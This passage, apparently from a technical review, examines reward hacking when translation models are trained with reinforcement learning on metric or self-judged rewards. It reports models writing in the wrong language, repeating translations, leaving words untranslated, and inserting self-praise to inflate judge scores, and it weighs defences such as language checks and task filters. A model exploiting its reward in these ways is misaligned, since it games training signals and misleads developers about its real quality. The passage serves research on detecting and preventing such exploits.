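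The amount of training data also mattered. With majority voting, He and colleagues saw no collapse over 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model always exploited the reward. Small sets probably change the model's general behaviour less. SSR-Zero's training set of 13,130 sentences is far larger than the sets that avoided collapse, although adapting a model to a single document before translating it might involve a similarly small set.

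### Models that write their own exercises

A model could also write its own training material, which would remove the need for human source sentences. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B-Base. One role, the proposer, writes short Python programs, and another, the solver, predicts what they print. The solver is rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreement among its 16 answers. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver does badly, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer claims. An optional filter admits only programs that run and give the same output twice.

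To rule out causes specific to Python, they repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language in which every valid program has exactly one output. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the invented language.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real output | real output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
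| real output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| claimed output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| real output | real output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| claimed output | real output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| real output | agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| claimed output | agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every combination of rewards worked with the filter on, but all of them failed in Python without it. Even a true reward became useless, because the pool filled with programs whose output changes from run to run. In the invented language, where that can't happen, only the agreement reward failed. It failed sooner when the proposer had access to real outputs. Pu and colleagues think this is because the proposer's cleaner programs made it easier for the solver's answers to converge on the same mistake.

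Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter, not the reward, determines whether training is stable. This is too strong as a general rule. In studies by Shafayat and colleagues and by He and colleagues, models collapsed even though they trained on existing mathematics problems with definite answers. A small pool of tasks may have helped keep Pu and colleagues' filtered runs stable. Late in one of those runs, fewer than 1% of new programs entered the pool, so the model mostly practised on old ones.

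SSR-Zero avoids part of this danger because its source sentences come from existing texts. But a filter that admits only tasks with one definite answer would reject every translation task. Letting the model write its own source sentences would be riskier, particularly in languages it knows poorly, where Xu and colleagues found that models write repetitively.

In runs with the agreement reward, Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the invalid programs through the filter. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy hardly changed. At 40%, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.004, but an average over several tests was still slightly above its starting value, and fell below it only at 70%. An average over many kinds of text could hide a similar failure in translation. Comparing the model's scores with human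 ratings of its translations during training would give an earlier warning.

### What could anchor a translation judge

In translation, the obvious equivalent of RLME's true answers is to include a reference translation in the judge's prompt for some sentences. One percent of SSR-Zero's data would be about 131 sentences, whose translations are already in the data. But a sentence has many good translations, so the judge can't reject one just because it differs from the reference, as it can reject a mathematical answer that differs from the true one.

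Evidence on how much a reference helps is mixed. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026), a reference generally improved language models' agreement with human judges more than the source sentence did, because the models compare texts more reliably when both are in the same language. But in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), adding a reference barely changed the agreement between Gemini-3-Flash and human raters. A weak judge may need a reference more than a strong one does. However, SSR-Zero's judge is weak, and giving it references for every sentence helped in one translation direction and hurt in the other.

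Rules about specific errors may be a closer match, because such a rule, like a true answer in mathematics, allows a clear verdict. Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 texts that leading models translate badly, in 109 languages, each with at least one such rule. For the Czech nurses, the rule is that the translation should not use the feminine word.

A rule covers only the error it describes, so training would still need the ordinary score for everything else. A rule also helps only if some candidates pass. If all 16 translations use the feminine word, they all fail and the rule gives GRPO no training signal. The most useful rules would therefore concern errors that the model makes only some of the time. Developers would have to write new rules, because training on the benchmark's rules would spoil the benchmark as a test.

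Ordinary programs can check some properties of every translation with very little computation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, reports that a model raised its reward by praising its own output. The team responded partly by having a rule-based program decide a share of the reward, so the judge's biases could not affect that share. In translation, a program could check the language, the numbers and any added quotation marks, but it would catch few errors of meaning.

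In Zhou's most successful remedy, which needs no outside information, the judge has to commit to its own answer before using the one it is judging. This cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. However, the judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself, presumably because only the model in training had to answer without reasoning. SSR-Zero's judge has no such advantage over its translator, so its own translation would often contain the same mistake.

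Developers could also use human ratings to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model during training on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that scores best. This limits the damage but leaves the reward as easy to exploit as before. For translation, people would have to rate a sample of outputs every hundred steps or so. Measuring a difference as small as SSR-Zero-7B's lead over the Instruct model would take hundreds of sentences each time, but a few dozen should be enough to notice a collapse.

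## How translation models exploit flawed rewards

SSR-Zero developed two odd behaviours during training, but neither did much damage. Translation models trained with metrics as rewards developed much more serious problems, and one of them almost entirely stopped writing in the requested language.

### Drift in SSR-Zero

SSR-Zero's outputs got shorter as its reasoning shrank to a stock sentence. Yang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where similar training usually makes outputs longer, and with MT-R1-Zero, whose outputs got shorter and then longer again. Adding COMET to the reward did not make SSR-Zero's reasoning longer either.

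The reasoning disappeared while translation scores rose. This is not reward hacking, because the reward requires a pair of reasoning tags but doesn't score the text between them. A model's reward therefore doesn't fall when it drops reasoning that doesn't improve its translations.

The quotation marks that SSR-Zero-7B began to add late in training are harder to classify. Part of the fall in its English-to-Chinese scores is a measurement problem, because the evaluation script did not strip the marks, and XCOMET and COMETKiwi scored the marked text lower. A small change to the script would fix that, but Yang and colleagues report no scores with the marks removed.

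The model was exploiting its reward if the judge scored a translation higher with the marks than without them. Even a one-point preference could have made the marks spread quickly, because GRPO magnifies small differences when the scores in a group are otherwise equal.

Even if the judge scored translations the same with or without the marks, the marks could have spread by accident, for instance because the first translations to contain them happened to be better in other ways. SSR-Zero has no KL penalty to limit such drift. The marks never appeared in the run with COMET, but that doesn't show whether the judge favoured them, because COMET would probably have discouraged them anyway. Using the judge to score a few hundred translations with and without the marks would settle this. Until then, it is safer to describe the marks as drift that the judge failed to penalise.

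### What a quality-estimation metric missed

The best measurements of reward hacking in translation come from Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*. They used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that covers about 100 languages, on text without translations. The reward was MetricX in QE mode, which scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). They tested the model on 1,414 translation directions, into and out of English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili.

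When MetricX was the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The model's score on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text the same way in every language, fell from 18.81 to 3.27 for translation into the seven languages and from 15.73 to 1.47 for translation out of them.

The model had probably started to write English whatever language the prompt asked for. The test has 101 directions into each of the seven languages and 101 out of each. Of these 1,414 directions, 107 are into English. That is 7.57%, exactly the share of outputs in the right language. Always writing Russian would give the same share, but the XCOMET scores make English the more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues gave wrong-language outputs the minimum score and report an average of 0.13 into the seven languages, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that scored about 0.9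 into English and 0 into the other six would average 0.13.

MetricX could not prevent this because its input contains the source and the translation but not the name of the target language. The table gives examples of the faults it missed.

| Fault | Requested direction | Output | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | English to Spanish | An accurate translation into Portuguese | −1.85 |
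| Paraphrase of the source | English to Chinese | A longer version of the sentence, still in English | −0.66 |
| Added content | English to Spanish | A correct translation, plus an invented sentence about antibiotics | −3.11 |
| Repeated translation | English to Chinese | The same translation twice, with two organisations' names wrong | −2.91 |

All four would pass for good translations on a 25-point scale. An exact copy of the source does better still, with a perfect score.

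Training can only reinforce an exploit that the model sometimes produces, but the exploit needn't be common. If the 7.67% of outputs originally in the wrong language were spread evenly, about 47% of groups of eight candidates would contain at least one. Each time MetricX scored such a candidate above its group's average, the model became more likely to use the wrong language again.

One exploit is to write the translation twice. MetricX and XCOMET can each score a translation with or without a reference, and their developers trained them on inputs that join the source, the translation and sometimes a reference. The second copy therefore looks like a reference that matches the translation perfectly. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct repeated its translation in 100% of cases in an early experiment. The larger Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B models did not do this.

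The evidence of omissions is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that average output length fell from 83 tokens to 40 with MetricX alone, compared with 62 for the reference translations. But English usually needs fewer tokens than languages such as Amharic or Burmese, so the switch to English may explain much of the fall.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes the same wrong-language exploit in English-to-Chinese translation. Training a Llama model with GRPO on two rewards raised its share of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%, because one of the rewards, TRank, gave good scores to text in other languages. A GPT model also scored the trained model's translations lower than the untrained model's. A Qwen model trained on the same kind of rewards improved. Yang and colleagues tested self-reward only on Qwen models, so SSR-Zero's good behaviour may not carry over to Llama.

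A heavy penalty for non-Chinese text brought the Llama model's share down to 1.2%. *MO-GRPO*'s own method, which rescales the rewards so that neither dominates, cut it to 5.6% without that penalty.

### Repairing the reward

Liu and colleagues' repaired reward, WALAR, adds two checks to MetricX. A language identification program gives the minimum score to any translation in the wrong language. For the rest, a word-alignment score measures how well the words of the source and the translation match up:

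$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x, y) + 20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2A}{m+n}$$

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of words in the source and the translation, and *A* is the number of pairs that an embedding model matches by meaning.

Suppose the source has ten words, and a good ten-word translation has nine matched pairs. Its *F*<sub>1</sub> is 0.90, worth 18 points. If the model adds eight words with no basis in the source, *F*<sub>1</sub> drops to 18/28, or 0.64, worth 12.9 points. A translation that leaves out half the sentence, with five words and five pairs, gets 0.67, worth 13.3 points. Either fault lowers the score by about five points, a penalty that MetricX alone might not apply. However, a free translation of an idiom also has few matching words, so this score probably favours literal translations.

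The alignment score also created a new loophole, because a source word matches itself perfectly and a model can therefore gain points by leaving words untranslated. The language identifier often missed these mixed sentences, so Liu and colleagues added another program that finds segments in other languages and masks them before the alignment score is calculated.

The table compares versions of the reward. Token counts are averages per translation.

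| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens | spBLEU, out of the seven | spBLEU, into the seven | XCOMET, into the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The language check corrected the output language but left spBLEU well below the untrained model's score. Liu and colleagues attribute this to added content. That can't be the whole explanation, since the translations were slightly shorter on average than the untrained model's.

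XCOMET nevertheless gives its highest score to the version without word alignment, so a team that relied on XCOMET would have chosen that version and missed the drop in spBLEU. The paper says that WALAR is best on both metrics, but its own figures show this only for spBLEU.

WALAR also improved results on tests less closely related to its reward. The average score given by Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to reference translations, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Human annotators preferred the WALAR model's translations from Azerbaijani to Portuguese in 42% of cases and the untrained model's in 24%. From English to Kannada, the shares were 51% and 10%.

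Some of the gain on trained metrics may still come from metric interference. Liu and colleagues also had the model write 32 translations of each sentence, then trained it to imitate the one with the highest WALAR reward. This simpler method achieved 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in XCOMET. The extra benefit of reinforcement learning was therefore larger on XCOMET, the metric more like its reward, though spBLEU may also undercount good paraphrases.

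WALAR's reward does not use references, but the team used them to set up the training. They selected language directions by their spBLEU scores, and chose a weight of 20 for word alignment because it gave the best spBLEU on a validation set. Raising the weight to 25 lowered average spBLEU from 19.71 to 16.66. A developer working on a language with no reference translations would have to make these choices without spBLEU scores.

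Other teams add a different second score to the reward. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a model learned to write vague paraphrases or copy source words because these scored well on semantic similarity. The team then rewarded BLEU as well as COMET. This combined reward needs a reference translation for every training sentence. Both scores then rose together, but this is weak evidence that the problem was fixed, because the model was trained to raise both.

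Garcia-Estrada and colleagues combined COMETKiwi with LaBSE to discourage translations that are fluent but unfaithful. The two scores correlated at only 0.53 on 5,060 translations, so each adds information. LaBSE can help against invented content, but because it compares meaning across languages, it would give a perfect score to a copy of the source.

### A reward model that the translator outgrew

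A reward model can also become less reliable because the translator changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *RIVAL* while training Qwen2.5-7B-Chat to translate subtitles from Chinese to English. They first trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those Qwen produced before this training. The reward model chose correctly 99.5% of the time, which the team attributes to the uniformity of the data. It may have learned to recognise which model produced a translation more than to judge the translation's quality.

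During GRPO training, the reward kept rising and the translations stayed a normal length. But the resulting model translated worse than one trained to imitate GPT-4o, and some high-scoring translations contained content that wasn't in the source. When GPT-4o scored the translations, they got closer to the quality of its own at first and then fell behind again. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model could not score the new translations accurately because it had been trained only on the original Qwen's translations.

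Their remedy is to train the two models in turn. After each round of translation training, the reward model learns to distinguish the latest translations from GPT-4o's, with some older translations mixed in. The table shows results on subtitles.

| Training | GPT-4o's average score | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
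| After retraining it once | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| After retraining it twice | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first retraining improved the scores from both GPT-4o and COMETKiwi. After the second, GPT-4o's score fell while COMETKiwi's rose slightly. The method trains the model to resemble GPT-4o, so GPT-4o is not a neutral judge.

To make training more stable, Li and colleagues also taught the reward model to predict BLEU scores. In a test on WMT data, over three rounds of English-to-Chinese training, BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14 without the predicted scores and rose from 34.76 to 39.39 with them. COMETKiwi rose either way. Li and colleagues did not report the same test on subtitles, so it is unclear whether predicting BLEU would have prevented the drop in GPT-4o's score there.

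SSR-Zero's live judge also changes along with its translator, but unlike *RIVAL*'s reward model, it never gets new examples of better translations that could correct a growing fault.

### Two metrics, a language check and a partial return

In August 2026, Xiaomi published a recipe that combines several defences against the exploitation of flawed rewards. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters that already translate between 46 languages. The reward is the average of the XCOMET and COMETKiwi scores, both computed without references, or zero if the output is in the wrong language. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

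They also filter the training data. The starting model translates each sentence eight times, and they keep the sentence only if the rewards average between 0.30 and 0.95 with a standard deviation of at least 0.05. This reduced about 264,000 examples to 31,572. On SSR-Zero's 100-point scale, the same rule would require a standard deviation of at least 5 points. It would discard a group in which eight translations score 95 and eight score 96, so a one-point preference for quotation marks could not produce a full-strength update. SSR-Zero would need to repeat the filtering during training because its outputs become more alike.

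Even with these defences, reinforcement learning lowered spBLEU. Han and colleagues recover part of the loss with checkpoint interpolation, which averages the weights of the model before and after reinforcement learning:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting α to 0.5 raised spBLEU by 2.79, 3.70 and 4.21 points for the three model sizes compared with the fully trained models, and lowered XCOMET by only about 0.5. The final models still score 1.21 points lower on spBLEU than the starting models on average, so reinforcement learning alone must have lowered it by about 4.8 points. XCOMET with references rose by 1.17 points overall.

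Han and colleagues regard the loss in spBLEU as less informative than the gains on trained metrics, since spBLEU penalises good alternative wording. spBLEU does have this flaw, but they measured the gains with XCOMET and COMETKiwi, which they also used as the reward. The paper has no human ratings to show which measure is right. The reward also has no check for added content or repeated translations, both of which metrics scored too highly in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

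Interpolation needs no further training, but it moves every weight part of the way back, partly undoing good changes as well as bad ones. Averaging SSR-Zero with its base model, which often fails to answer a translation request properly, could bring that fault back. A copy saved shortly before the quotation marks appeared would probably be a better choice.

### Whether a self-judge would catch these faults

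Yang and colleagues observed only the shorter reasoning and the quotation marks under self-reward. They did not count wrong-language outputs, copies, additions, omissions or repeated translations, so any prediction about these faults is inferred from the judge's prompt and how similar judges behave.

A self-judge should catch translations in the wrong language better than MetricX does, because its prompt includes the target language and an instruction to give zero to a translation in any other language, including a copy or paraphrase of the source. SSR-Zero-7B could hardly have received high ratings from human annotators if it often wrote in the wrong language. The protection is weaker for languages the judge handles poorly, which might explain the suspiciously high Kazakh scores. A language identification program doesn't depend on the judge's ability, so adding one would be sensible even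 for languages the judge handles well.

Detecting added or missing content is a more likely weakness. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger relative of SSR-Zero's judge, was poor at comparing how faithful two translations were. The few published verdicts from SSR-Zero's own judge are mixed. Outputs stayed at an average of 60–70 tokens, including the stock sentence of reasoning, so the model probably did not add much text. Average length is weaker evidence about small omissions, and a fluent translation that leaves out one clause could still score highly.

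The repeated-translation trick should not work in the same way on SSR-Zero's judge. The judge has no separate mode for references, and its prompt has a rule that an output containing several translations scores zero. A weak judge might fail to apply that rule, but it would not treat the repeated translation as a matching reference.

However, a language model that judges translations can be influenced by text that MetricX would not interpret. For example, in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which covers a different task, the models learned to insert self-praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt, because this raised their scores.

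Rule-based checks make up only a tenth of the reward where they are available, so the team added two other defences. The judge's instructions require an exact match for content that has only one correct form, so praise does not raise the score for that content. A program also removes the model's reasoning before the output goes to the judge. The team considers these measures effective but does not report how much each one helped.

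SSR-Zero already removes the reasoning, and its judge is instructed to give zero to comments on the translation. But the translation comes last in the judge's prompt, directly before the judge's answer. If a translation ended with text that looked like the start of a favourable verdict, the judge might continue it, especially if the judge were a base model, which is trained mostly to continue text. The translator and judge also share weights, so phrases that the model tends to write when translating may also raise the scores it gives when judging. Nobody has reported this in self-rewarded translation, and the model would have to produce such text by chance before training could reinforce it.

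The lack of reported exploits is only mildly reassuring. Yang and colleagues saw scores fall on XCOMET and COMETKiwi, inspected the outputs, and found the quotation marks. A fault that those metrics also miss would not have lowered the scores. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, XCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.90 out of 100, although the request was for Chinese.
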